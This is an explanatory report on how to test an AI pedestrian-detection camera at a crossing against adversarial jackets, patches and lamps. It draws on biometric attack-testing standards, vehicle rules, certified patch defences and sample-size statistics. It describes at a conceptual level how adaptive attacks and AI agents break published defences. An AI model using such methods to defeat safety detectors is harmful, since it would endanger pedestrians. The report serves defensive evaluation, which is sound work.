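The draft does cover interference. The tester places a second lidar or a light source half a metre away, records at least 100 frames with and without it, and counts the points that have moved. This is the draft's closest test to a deliberate attack with light, but it uses real or simulated sunlight that has not been tuned to deceive that particular lidar. The draft's scope also excludes cybersecurity.

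### Does robustness to weather predict robustness to attacks?

The evidence so far suggests that robustness to common perturbations, such as changes in weather and light, does not carry over to adversarial attacks, so a provider probably can't save work by addressing only one. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) concluded from their experiments that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

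The largest comparison of detectors, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), tested 61 of them against digital attacks and 25 types of artificial corruption. Detectors that did well on ordinary pictures also tended to do well on corrupted ones, but the paper found no correlation between robustness to corruptions and robustness to attacks. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because the paper used each detector's score on its worst corruption, and nearly all of them scored close to zero under simulated motion blur or fog. Scores that similar leave little chance for a correlation to appear. Among segmentation models, the paper did find a weak positive correlation between the two kinds of robustness for one kind of attack.

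*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) avoids that problem with a smaller experiment, which narrowed one layer of an image classifier step by step. As the layer narrowed, accuracy on images with corruptions such as blur and noise fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, in line with accuracy on clean images, while robustness to attacks was low at every width.

A likely explanation is that fog and blur alter the whole picture in a regular way, whereas small adversarial perturbations look like meaningless noise, as *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) points out. A detector can learn to cope with low contrast and still have the weaknesses that an attacker searches for.

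Defending a model against adversarial attacks doesn't reliably make it robust to ordinary changes either. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) accepts an earlier finding that adversarial training can make a model worse on data that differ from its training data, but identifies exceptions when the training attacks are small. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence against adversarial examples made a classifier substantially more robust to ordinary changes, even though attackers had already bypassed it.

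Good results in fog are therefore no evidence that the crossing camera will detect a person in a patterned jacket, and a detector hardened against patches still needs to be tested in fog. Fog also lowers the contrast of both the pattern and the wearer, so it might weaken the attack or help hide the wearer. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* applied its attacks and corruptions separately, so a tester would have to photograph the jacket in fog to learn their combined effect.

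## Which sectors already have fixed tests?

Biometrics, the recognition of people by face, fingerprint, iris or voice, has the most developed tests against physical attacks. Laboratories attack real sensors with printed photos, masks and fake fingers, and a product fails if too many attacks succeed. Road vehicles also have fixed tests, some of which use a pedestrian dummy, but none of the main vehicle rules specifies a test with an object designed to deceive the AI.

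### Photos, masks and fake fingers

A presentation attack is a physical attack on a biometric sensor. For example, an attacker might hold a photo of a phone's owner up to the camera, wear a mask or press a gelatine finger onto the fingerprint reader. Presentation attack detection software is designed to distinguish such objects from a living person.

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines how to measure this software's performance but doesn't standardise the detection methods themselves (ISO, 2023). A Czech database of product rules reproduces the English text of the current edition (Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3*, 2024).

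The standard groups attack objects by how they are made. If a laboratory prints 15 people's faces on the same printer, it has 15 objects of one type. The standard also distinguishes impostors, who want the system to take them for someone else, from concealers, who want it not to recognise them. A person who wears a patterned jacket to hide from the crossing camera resembles a concealer.

For each attack type, the tester calculates the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER):

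APCER = 1 − (1/N) × Σ Resᵢ,

where N is the number of attacks of that type, and Resᵢ is 1 if the software classifies attempt i as an attack and 0 if it accepts it as genuine. If the software recognises 48 of 60 masks, the rate is 1 − 48/60 = 20%.

The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) covers honest users:

BPCER = (1/N_BF) × Σ Resᵢ,

where N_BF is the number of genuine attempts. If the software wrongly flags 10 of 500, the rate is 2%.

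Neither APCER nor BPCER is useful alone, because software that rejects everyone has an APCER of 0% and a BPCER of 100%. The standard forbids testers from averaging the two, but they may report the BPCER at a fixed APCER. For example, "BPCER20" is the share of honest users flagged as attackers when the software misses one attack in 20.

An impostor who gets past this software still has to match the victim's face or fingerprint. Testers of complete systems that check a claimed identity therefore report the impostor attack presentation accept rate, the attack success rate for the whole system. This rate depends heavily on the matching threshold. In one of the standard's illustrations, a strict threshold accepts no attacks but rejects 65% of genuine users, while a looser one rejects 1% of genuine users but accepts 41% of attacks.

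Here the standard does require testers to add the two error rates, which gives totals of 65% and 42%. The looser threshold looks better on this measure, although few banks would choose it. A similar sum for the crossing camera would treat a missed pedestrian and an unnecessary red light as equally bad.

### The worst type of attack

Suppose a laboratory tests a face recognition system with three types of attack:

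| Attack type | Trials | Failures | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 60 | 1 | 1.7% |
| Photo on a phone screen | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Paper mask | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All types pooled | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

The attacker's best option matters most, as with the worst case in IEEE 3129, so 20% describes the risk better than 7.2%. The pooled rate is also easy to improve without changing the product. If the laboratory adds three more types of printed photo and the system detects all 180 added attacks, the pooled rate falls to 13/360 = 3.6%, while the worst-type rate stays at 20%.

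ISO/IEC 30107-3 recommends the worst-type rate, the share of attacks missed for the type the software detects least well, for judging how well software detects attacks up to a given level of difficulty. Testers don't have to report this figure separately, but they must report the rate for every type, so a buyer can always find the worst one. According to the standard, attackers who chose their methods at random or for convenience would succeed less often than this rate suggests.

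An attacker's success rate can exceed even the worst-type rate. The standard warns that the results provide no information about untested attacks. For example, a system that detects every photo and paper mask may still accept a silicone mask.

### Where the pass levels come from

ISO/IEC 30107-3 doesn't set a maximum error rate. The Biometrics Security iTC (2023), a technical group that writes security requirements for biometric products, complained to NIST that the 2017 edition mainly defined metrics and gave little information on how to run the tests. Certification schemes supply the test procedure and the pass level.

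The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes logins without passwords, runs the best-documented program of fixed tests. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers the biometric sensors and software in devices such as phones, as well as remote identity checking, in which software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document.

An accredited laboratory tests both kinds in the same way:

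1. It registers 15 people with the system.
2. It chooses 14 types of attack, six easy and eight harder. It must tailor four of the harder ones to the product's technology.
3. It makes one attack object of each type for each person, 210 in total.
4. It checks that the objects work, for example by trying them on another system that has no attack detection.
5. It attacks the product ten times with each object. That makes 150 trials per type and 2,100 altogether.

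The fourth step would matter just as much for adversarial patches, because a badly printed patch that fools no detector would make any camera look robust.

The limits are:

| Certificate | Limit for each attack type | Failures allowed in 150 trials | Limit for all types together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device, levels 1 and 1+ | 15% | 22 | None |
| Device, levels 2 and 2+ | 7% | 10 | None |
| Remote identity check | 7% | 10 | 4%, or 84 failures in 2,100 trials |

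The two limits for remote checks catch different weaknesses. A product that fails ten times against every type of attack stays within the limit for each type, but its 140 failures make a pooled rate of 6.7%, which exceeds the pooled limit. A product that fails only against paper masks might have a pooled rate of just 2% but still exceed the limit for that type.

The product may also reject no more than 5% or 7% of genuine users, depending on the certificate. Without this limit, a vendor could pass the attack tests by making the product reject nearly everyone.

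#### How strict is 7%?

The limit is stricter than it looks because a product must meet it for each of 14 types. A product with a true error rate of 5% for every type would have about an 87% chance of at most ten failures in 150 independent trials of one type, but only a 0.87¹⁴ ≈ 14% chance of doing so for all 14. With a true rate of 2%, it would almost always pass. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below the limit.

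A product with one weakness is more likely to pass. If its true error rate is 10% for paper masks and close to zero for everything else, it passes about 11% of the time. For genuine users, the scheme allows for chance by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval to be below the limit, but for attacks it uses only the measured rate.

The 7% also applies to a single transaction, and a remote identity service may allow up to five. If the five were independent, an attacker would have about a 30% chance (1 − 0.93⁵) of getting in. The real figure is probably lower, since a mask that fails once is likely to fail again.

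The limits have changed several times. In January 2018, a draft required an error rate below 20% for most types and below 50% for all of them. The 2020 version set a limit of 7%, and a year later the scheme added the easier 15% level. A working group chose these figures. They are not a scientific finding about how much risk is acceptable, but they let a buyer compare two products.

#### What the scheme leaves out

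FIDO sorts attacks into three levels by the time, skill and equipment they need. The 14 required types come from the lower two levels, which include printed photos, paper masks, and deepfake videos made with cheap tools and shown on a screen. Silicone masks and 3D-printed faces belong to the top level, so a certified product may never have been tested against them.

The laboratory must also give the vendor its recipes and materials well before the test. This helps laboratories and vendors agree on what they are testing, but lets a vendor train its software on those materials. The four tailored types only partly make up for this, because the laboratory must share their recipes too.

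Digital attacks get much less attention. In an injection attack, someone bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video directly into the software. For remote identity checks, the vendor must document its protection against such attacks, and the laboratory checks the document. IEEE 3129, by contrast, includes no physical attacks.

Natural conditions also get less attention. Testers vary lighting, pose and expression, for example, while genuine users log in, but they may not test an environment if its only effect would be to make the product reject more of those users. That makes sense for a phone, whose owner can type a PIN instead, but a pedestrian has no such fallback if the crossing camera misses them in the dark.

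### When one success is enough to fail

Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of IT products, uses a stricter rule. According to ISO/IEC 30107-3, a biometric product with attack detection must first pass a performance test much like FIDO's. The evaluator then tries to defeat the product, using no more time, skill and equipment than the chosen security level allows.

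The product fails if the evaluator can build a "golden fake", the standard's term for an object that repeatedly deceives the product. This applies even if the product had a good average in the first test. In the example above, a system that stopped 48 of 60 paper masks would fail if even one of the other 12 repeatedly deceived it.

This rule would suit adversarial patches well, but the result depends on the evaluator's skill. One evaluator may find a golden fake that another misses, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same product.

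Attack detection isn't always compulsory either. ISO/IEC 30107-3 notes that a border gate constantly supervised by an officer may not need it, while a cash machine that relies on biometrics alone probably does. A draft of the Biometrics Security iTC's own Common Criteria module lists it as a "selection-based" requirement, which applies only if the developer makes a particular choice elsewhere in the document.

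### The new European specifications

In 2026, CEN published much of CEN/TS 18212, a series on evaluating biometric products in general. The first part, CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), introduces "application profiles". Each profile describes one use of biometrics and specifies the tests and acceptance criteria for it. The sponsor of an evaluation names the profile and one of three assurance levels: basic, substantial or high.

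The evaluation has three phases. The laboratory checks that the product works with other equipment, then measures its ordinary performance, and finally attacks it. If the product fails the second phase, the laboratory may skip the third.

Part 5, on faces, is listed in Germany as a June 2026 edition (CEN (2026)). The final draft, CEN's *Personal identification* (2026), contains separate tests for changes in background, lighting, facial expression and the angle of the face. Its attack tests differ from one profile to the next:

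| Attack test | Identity check by video call | Door access |
|---|---|---|
| Still images | No | Yes |
| Videos | Yes | Yes |
| Low-cost masks | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced masks | Yes | Yes |
| Make-up | Yes | Yes |
| Injected data | Yes | No |
| Blended photo of two people at registration | No | Yes |

The differences follow from the threat model. On a video call, the attacker controls the computer and can replace the camera's picture, which is much harder to do with a reader fixed to a wall. A still photo presumably works poorly against a live call.

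Each detailed profile ends with criteria for the overall verdict, and CEN says the profiles set the test parameters. A general document can therefore define the tests once and leave the figures to a profile for each use. The draft standards for the AI Act have no comparable profiles, and one for "pedestrian detection at a signal-controlled crossing" would be a natural addition.

Part 3 of the series deals with software updates. CEN's *Personal identification* (2026) has a clause on products based on machine learning, including those that keep learning after evaluation. For these, it covers the period between evaluations, which suggests that a single pass is not meant to last for the product's whole life.

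CEN (2018) had already adapted ISO/IEC 30107 to a single use, automated border gates. The final draft of ISO/IEC 30107-4, which covers mobile devices, includes a FIDO profile (ISO), so figures first set by an industry scheme later became part of the international standard.

CEN/TS 18212 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act because the Commission has not cited it. Much of the series also concerns identity checks, which, like the passport gate, are not high-risk under the Act's entry for biometrics. Most of the systems that the best tests cover therefore don't need them to comply with Article 15.

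### Results from independent laboratories

In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs that look for signs of an attack in ordinary photos and videos of faces. The programs came from 45 developers. NIST used nine types of attack, and the results varied widely between types as well as between programs. A buyer who saw only an average across the nine could easily choose a program that was weak against the most likely attack.

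Commercial results tend to look better, but companies have no reason to announce bad ones. Biometric Update's *FaceTec reveals success in advanced biometric PAD, IAD tests by BixeLab, Ingenium* reports that the face recognition company FaceTec had a 0% failure rate in attack tests at several levels by the laboratory BixeLab. The number of trials also matters, since zero failures in 150 independent trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%.

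Certification schemes increasingly address injected data. In July 2026, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, issued new criteria based on NIST's revised identity guidelines. Those guidelines add requirements for detecting injection attacks (Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*).

### Road vehicles

Cars already have a fixed test for detecting pedestrians. UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, requires a tester to drive towards a dummy that crosses the road at 5 km/h. The tester repeats each scenario, and no more than 10% of the pedestrian runs may fail. The test takes place in good daylight, and the dummy doesn't wear an adversarial patch. Even so, the crossing camera has no test that specifies an object, a speed and an acceptance criterion together.

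UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without the driver's constant attention. If a system works at up to 60 km/h, its sensors must detect other road users at least 46 metres ahead. The manufacturer must also show that wear and ageing won't reduce the range below this minimum. No AI standard requires as much for a street camera that has been scratched.

The broader documents prescribe a process instead. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't see a pedestrian against a low sun. The manufacturer looks for the conditions that lead to such hazards ("triggering conditions"), sets its own acceptance criteria and gathers evidence that the remaining risk is low enough. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it would cover a shop-bought jacket that happens to confuse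 the detector but not one designed to confuse it.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this approach and the older rules on faulty electronics to AI. It calls for the manufacturer to provide safety requirements, suitable data, tests and a reasoned argument that the AI is safe enough. It doesn't prescribe a set of adversarial patches or a maximum attack success rate.

UN Regulation 155 covers deliberate attacks and has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. The manufacturer must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test whether its protective measures work. An annex lists threats to consider, including manipulation of what a sensor records, for example by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox. The regulation doesn't require a test with stickers on road signs, though a manufacturer could reasonably count them as this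 kind of threat.

The UN's general text on automated driving, prepared for adoption in 2026, also relies mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, backed by audits, track tests and road tests. The safety case could include a test with a physical adversarial object if the manufacturer or the authority thought it necessary.

The safety case approach has an advantage because a car meets far more situations than any list of tests could cover. But the experiments with attacked traffic signs gave such varied results that a manufacturer's choice of attack could determine the outcome. Adding a few compulsory test objects to the safety case would at least make the results comparable.

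Tests for medical devices are partly fixed. IEC 60601-1-2, on electromagnetic interference, fixes the strength of the radio field in the test, generally 3 volts per metre for hospital equipment and 10 for equipment used at home. The manufacturer defines which functions must keep working. A camera standard could likewise fix the fog, lamp and printed patch used in the test, and let the provider justify the permitted number of misses.

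### What could carry over to a street camera

Biometric systems are easier to test because their task is narrow. One person stands close to a sensor, usually wants to be recognised, and gets a yes or a no within about 30 seconds. If the match is uncertain, the system can refuse and ask for a PIN. The crossing camera, by contrast, has to detect any number of people who may not know it is there, at different distances and in any weather. Its fallback is to hold the cars at red, which works only if the system detects that something is wrong.

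The attacker's aim is also different. FIDO's pass levels concern impostors, who must both look genuine and match a particular person. Someone hiding from the crossing camera only has to keep the pedestrian score below the threshold. ISO/IEC 30107-3 has metrics for concealers, but these measure whether a system recognises a known person, not whether it detects a person at all.

Laboratories testing adversarial robustness could partly adopt FIDO's approach of listing attack types. They could list printed jackets, stickers on the lens, lamps and readable signs, as FIDO lists photos and masks. But two paper masks of the same type differ mainly in whose face they show, so testing 15 of them gives a fair idea of how the next one will perform. Adversarial jackets can differ in how well their patterns are optimised, so the next one may be much more effective than the first 15. Laboratories could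 partly address this by designing some of the patterns against the product itself, as in FIDO's tailored attacks.

Repeatable laboratory work carries over best. To test a street camera, a laboratory can still make a jacket from a written recipe, check that it deceives a reference detector and have 15 people each cross ten times. The difficulty is the number of conditions. With 14 attack types, that makes 2,100 crossings, or 35 hours at one minute each. Repeating them in three kinds of light and at two camera heights would take 210 hours, not including tests in fog.

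## What would a sound test plan look like, and what would a pass prove?

No published standard contains a test with real attacks on a street camera, so the crossing camera's provider would have to write its own. In a sound plan, the provider defines the failure, the conditions, the attacks and the acceptance criterion in writing before the first test run. The numbers in the plan below are illustrative and don't come from any standard.

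### A plan for the crossing camera

| Part of the plan | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Harm | A car hits someone because traffic got a green light while that person was on the crossing |
| Failure | Traffic gets a green light at any moment while a person is between the kerbs. Each crossing counts once |
| Operating conditions | 5, 10, 15 or 20 metres from the camera; daylight, street lighting, or street lighting with one lamp out; clear air, heavy rain, or fog with 50 metres' visibility |
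| Threat model | The attacker wants to hide a person, has a copy of the detector, knows its defences, and can reach the lens with a pole but not the cable or the computer |
| Attack types | Printed jacket, patterned umbrella, poster beside the crossing, sticker on the lens cover, lamp aimed at the lens, plain cardboard box held in front of the body |
| Acceptance criterion | For each attack type, fewer than 1% of crossings fail, with 95% confidence. Traffic waits unnecessarily in at most 2% of signal cycles |
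| Triggers for retesting | New software, a new camera or mounting height, a newly published attack, a failure in service, or two years since the last test |

The laboratory would run the test on a closed road with the real camera and traffic light controller. It should set the controller to give traffic a green light as soon as the system reports an empty crossing. Otherwise, the red phase might last long enough for a pedestrian to cross safely even if the system missed them, and the test would not reveal the error.

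A count of failures per crossing reflects the effects of the tracker and the controller. Driving researchers use similar measures. For example, *AD²* (2026) counts an attacked car's collisions and the red lights it runs, and measures how much of its route it completes.

The test plan needs the limit on unnecessary waiting because, without it, a system that kept traffic at red all day would pass every attack test. The laboratory also needs control runs in which the same people cross in plain clothes under the same conditions. Before the attack tests, it should confirm that each printed pattern hides its wearer from a reference detector.

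New software should trigger a full set of attack tests, because retraining can remove one weakness and create another. A newly published attack should also trigger tests, but only of that attack, even if nothing about the camera has changed.

### How many crossings are enough?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

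p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in 300 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 0.99%, which just meets the 1% criterion. After only 20 runs without a failure, the bound is 14%, so 20 clean runs with one jacket in one kind of fog are weak evidence about that combination.

The plan also has to name the statistical method. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026), a paper about protecting AI agents from forged memories, also had no successful attacks in 300 trials but gives an upper bound of 1.3%. It uses a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, whereas the formula above puts the whole 5% at one end. Both methods are legitimate, but the same 300 crossings would pass under the formula and fail under the two-sided interval.

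A rule that allows no failures can reject good systems. If a system's true failure rate is 0.1% for every attack type, ten times better than the criterion, it has a 74% chance of passing 300 runs of one type. Its chance of passing all six types, 1,800 runs in total, is only about 17%. The plan could instead allow one failure in 473 runs for each attack type, which supports the same 1% bound. This would raise the system's chance of passing all six to about 60%, but would require 2,838 runs.

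The provider has to choose between these rules before the test. If it planned 300 runs but extended the series to 473 after seeing one failure, a system with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 7.5% chance of passing instead of 5%.

#### Frames and people are not independent

A provider could try to save time by counting video frames instead of crossings. But neighbouring frames look alike, so if the detector finds someone in one frame, it will probably find them in the next. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the number of independent frames that the recording is worth:

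n_eff = N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where N is the number of crossings, m is the number of frames in each, and ρ is the correlation between frames of the same crossing. At ρ = 0 every frame is a fresh trial, and at ρ = 1 all the frames of a crossing have the same result.

For 30 crossings of 100 frames with a correlation of 0.5, this gives

n_eff = 3,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 59.4.

With no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/59.4), or about 4.9% per frame. A provider that treated all 3,000 frames as independent would report 0.1%, which is almost 50 times lower. A faster camera that recorded 1,000 frames per crossing would raise the effective sample size only to about 60, while 30 more crossings would double it.

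The tester can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every frame has the same result. They have to estimate it from an earlier test in which some frames failed, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that worst case, the 30 crossings count as 30 trials, and the bound rises to 9.5%.

Crossings by the same person are also correlated, since height, gait and build stay the same. Suppose 25 people each cross 12 times with one type of attack, and the correlation between one person's crossings is 0.1. The 300 runs are then equivalent to 300 / (1 + 11 × 0.1) ≈ 143 independent runs, and no failures would put the rate below about 2.1%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give. However many times those 25 people cross, their runs can't be equivalent to more than 25/0.1 = 250 independent ones, which leaves the bound at about 1.2%. With 108 people crossing four times each, the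 runs would be equivalent to about 332 independent ones, and the system could meet the criterion.

### Choosing among 216 combinations

Four distances, three light levels, three weather states and six attack types make 4 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 216 combinations. At 20 runs each, that is 4,320 runs, or 72 hours at one minute per run, not counting control runs.

Testing only a few convenient combinations of attack and situation would be risky, because the same attack can work in one situation and fail in another. In *Safety2Drive* (2025), a collection of test scenarios for self-driving cars, adversarial patches clearly weakened object detection in a scenario called "Opposing Passing" but had little effect in right turns. Camouflage patterns showed the opposite trend. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found that attacks did more damage at junctions with tight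 curves or merging lanes, regardless of which driving model was tested.

A covering array is a more systematic way to shorten the list. It includes every possible combination of any two settings (or any three, if the tester wants more), but not every combination of all four. For the crossing, 24 combinations are enough to include every pair. To build the list, number the attack types from 0 to 5 (a) and the distances from 0 to 3 (d), and take all 24 pairs of a and d. Then:

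light level = remainder of (a + d) / 3

weather state = remainder of (a + 2d) / 3.

Every light level then occurs with every attack type, distance and weather state, and every weather state occurs with every attack type and distance. The list needs at least 24 tests, because six attack types and four distances make 24 pairs, each needing its own test. The saving grows as the plan covers more conditions. If the laboratory also tested people both walking and standing still, the full list would double to 432 combinations, but 24 tests could still include every pair.

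The list of 24 can miss failures that need three settings at once. If the jacket works only at 15 metres with one lamp out, the list has a one-in-three chance of including that case. According to *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019), studies of real software found that tests of two- to four-way combinations can reveal more than 90% of failures. A detector's weaknesses may not follow the same pattern, and in this plan, covering every four-way combination means testing all 216.

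A covering array can also miss a failure that occurs between two tested values. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must reduce continuous quantities, such as distance, to a finite set of values. Testers therefore usually add random sampling, which here could mean some runs at randomly chosen distances.

A shorter list doesn't reduce the number of crossings needed for each attack type. With 24 combinations at 20 runs each, every attack type gets only 80 runs, and no failures would put its rate below just 3.7%. The table shows what it takes to reach 300, assuming one minute per run and ten minutes to set up each combination:

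| What the list includes | Combinations | Runs at 20 each | Runs for at least 300 per attack type | Total time for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 24 | 480 | 1,800 (75 each) | 34 hours |
| Every three settings | 72 | 1,440 | 1,800 (25 each) | 42 hours |
| Everything | 216 | 4,320 | 1,944 (9 each) | 68 hours |

The middle row looks like the best choice, because the laboratory can cover every combination of three settings in only eight hours more than the shortest list takes. But if changing the set-up takes only a minute or two, it is better to spread the runs thinly over all 216 combinations. Nine runs of a combination that fails one time in five have an 87% chance of exposing the failure, while a list that omits that combination has no chance of exposing it.

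To allow for correlation, the plan could keep the 72 combinations and run 36 crossings in each, divided among the 108 people. That comes to 2,592 crossings, which would take about 55 hours including set-up.

### Why the bound covers only the attacks tried

If the camera passed, the provider could say with 95% confidence that this version of the system fails in fewer than 1% of crossings made under the tested conditions, by people like those in the test, with the same jackets and lamps. The result would not support a claim without those limits.

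The calculation treats the runs as a random sample of the crossings that the claim covers. That is reasonable for people and roughly reasonable for weather, but an attacker doesn't pick a pattern at random. Suppose one pattern in 100 reliably hides its wearer. A laboratory that tests 20 random patterns has an 82% chance of including none that work. An attacker with a copy of the detector can try 1,000 patterns on a computer and will almost certainly find one that works. The detector's failure rate against a jacket with that pattern could be close to 100%, and the laboratory would not have discovered this by running more crossings with its original 20 jackets.

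#### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence in use. Defences have a poor record against such attacks. Besides the sets of ten and 13 defences that researchers broke, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) cites a study of nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, seven of which relied on "obfuscated gradients". A gradient shows an attacker which small changes to the input will increase the model's error fastest. These seven defences hid that information without removing the weakness, and the researchers found ways around all of them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than 30 peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

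Standard attack software can also miss a weakness because it is designed for the wrong goal. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add dummy labels to a classifier. An attack designed only to stop the classifier from choosing the correct label will push the image towards a dummy label and count this as a success, even though the defence still works. The test therefore overestimates the defence's robustness. Something similar could happen at the crossing if the detector had an "unidentified object" label that also kept the cars' light red. An attack that lowered only the pedestrian score might never turn the light green, while one that lowered both scores might do so easily.

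*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 defences, mostly on pedestrian detection, using 94 types of patches and 94,000 images. Adaptive attacks substantially bypassed several of them. One defence, PAD, held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a complex model that makes it hard to optimise an attack. This is only moderately reassuring, since the seven broken defences had also been hard to optimise against until somebody found another way. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow to detect a pedestrian crossing the road.

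One of the better defences, NAPGuard, was retrained on a large set of patches. On five types of patches that were in the training set, the detector's average precision for people was 85% to 86%. On two types that weren't, it was 73% and 71%, a drop that a test reusing the training patches would have missed.

The defences ranked differently against printed patches than on image files. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 types of printed patch at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from different angles and in five levels of light. PAD, one of the best defences on image files, did worse than many others in this test because it often mistook people for patches and removed them from the picture, which would be dangerous at a crossing.

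For the crossing camera, the laboratory could take half of the patterns for each attack type from a fixed list, so that buyers can compare products. A tester would design the other half against the complete system, with access to the detector, its defences and the controller's rule, in a fixed time, such as four weeks. The camera would fail if even one pattern repeatedly hid its wearer, as with a "golden fake" in biometric testing. If the tester found no such pattern, the result would show only that this tester found none in four weeks.

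AI agents can do some of the work of attacking defences. In early 2025, the best agent in Carlini and colleagues' benchmark broke 21% of the real-world defences without help, and models have improved greatly since. A threat model written today should include an attacker who has such an agent.

### Certified patch defences

A certified defence offers a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the result. The best-known method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture with masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 36 square masks, placed so that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is.

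To certify a picture, the tester takes the original without a patch and applies every single mask and every pair of masks, 666 versions in all. If the classifier gets all of them right, the proof goes as follows:

1. When an attacker adds a patch, one of the masks hides it completely. With that mask in place, the picture is the same as the masked original, so the classifier gets it right, and adding any second mask doesn't change the answer.
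2. A wrong label can't be equally stable. Whichever mask produced it, adding the mask that hides the patch gives a masked original again, and the classifier returns the correct label.
3. The software therefore looks for a label that survives every second mask, and only the correct one can.

The certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that pass this check. The figures vary widely with the task and the size of the patch:

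| Test | Patch, as a share of the picture | Share certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet photographs | 0.5% | 63.5% |
| The same | 2% | 53.4% |
| PatchCleanser on traffic signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 1.7% to 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser on traffic signs, trained with masks | 2.4% | 53.5% to 60.0% |
| ObjectSeeker on object detectors, patch far from the object | 1% | 35% to 68% of objects |
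| ObjectSeeker on object detectors, patch on the object | 1% | 12% to 23% of objects |

The PatchCURE figures come from Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*. The traffic sign figures come from Saxena and colleagues. They explain that results are low under ordinary training because a mask large enough to hide the patch can also hide the number in the middle of a speed limit sign, which makes 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

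*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.5% on ImageNet for patches of 2%. But the four theorems in its main text concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, not how the software picks the final label. The software picks a label that appears exactly k times, where k is the number of masks that hide the patch. An attacker who made one wrong label appear exactly k times among the other masked pictures would seem to satisfy the same rule. The PatchCURE figures are therefore a safer guide.

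The two ObjectSeeker rows are the most relevant to the crossing. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapted masking to detectors, and the jacket corresponds to a patch on the object. A patch covering 1% of the crossing camera's picture measures 144 by 144 pixels. It could cover 58% of a pedestrian whose box measures 100 by 250, so it isn't surprising that few people remain certifiable. The definition is generous, since an object counts if the detector finds any part of it. This may be enough for a crossing, where the controller needs only a signal that somebody is there.

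Certificates also depend on the number of patches. In a small test with two patches of 0.5% each, ObjectSeeker certified 24.6% of objects when the patches were near the object and 5.1% when they were on it. Zhou and colleagues note that PatchCURE can't certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, each about 4.6% of the picture. The guarantee might therefore not cover someone with a pattern on both the jacket and the umbrella.

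The usual certificate is also limited because it comes from clean test pictures with known answers. In service, a picture may already contain a patch, and PatchCURE can't certify one that has fooled the underlying model. MRCert sometimes can, and it returned a certified correct label for 35.1% of such ImageNet pictures with patches of 0.5% and for 24.8% with patches of 2%.

The certificates are stricter than necessary in one respect, because they allow any pixel values inside the patch, although a printer can't produce every colour and daylight changes the ones it does produce. A defence without a certificate may do better against the patches people use. With one common detector and one type of attack, Zheng and colleagues measured an average precision of 69% with the certified defence ObjectSeeker and 87% with NutNet, which offers no guarantee. A provider that uses a certified defence should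 report the certified share and patch size alongside the results of the physical attack tests.

The provider could also use the certificate to calculate a result per crossing. It would film people in plain clothes and count the crossings in which the defence certifies the pedestrian in three successive frames, early enough to keep the traffic at red. This figure might be higher than the share of individual frames certified, because a crossing needs only three successive certified frames to count.

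### Testing a second sensor

A thermal camera might detect a person in a patterned jacket, since ink has little effect on body heat. How much it helps depends on how the system combines the two sensors. Suppose each sensor misses 10% of attacked crossings and their misses are independent. If either sensor can hold the cars at red, the system fails only when both miss, in 1% of crossings. If both must detect the person, it fails when either misses, in 19%.

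Independence is a strong assumption, because fog or a large umbrella can affect both sensors. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two sensors each miss 10% of the time and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, both will miss together 5.5% of the time. A provider that tested them separately and multiplied their miss rates would report 1%.

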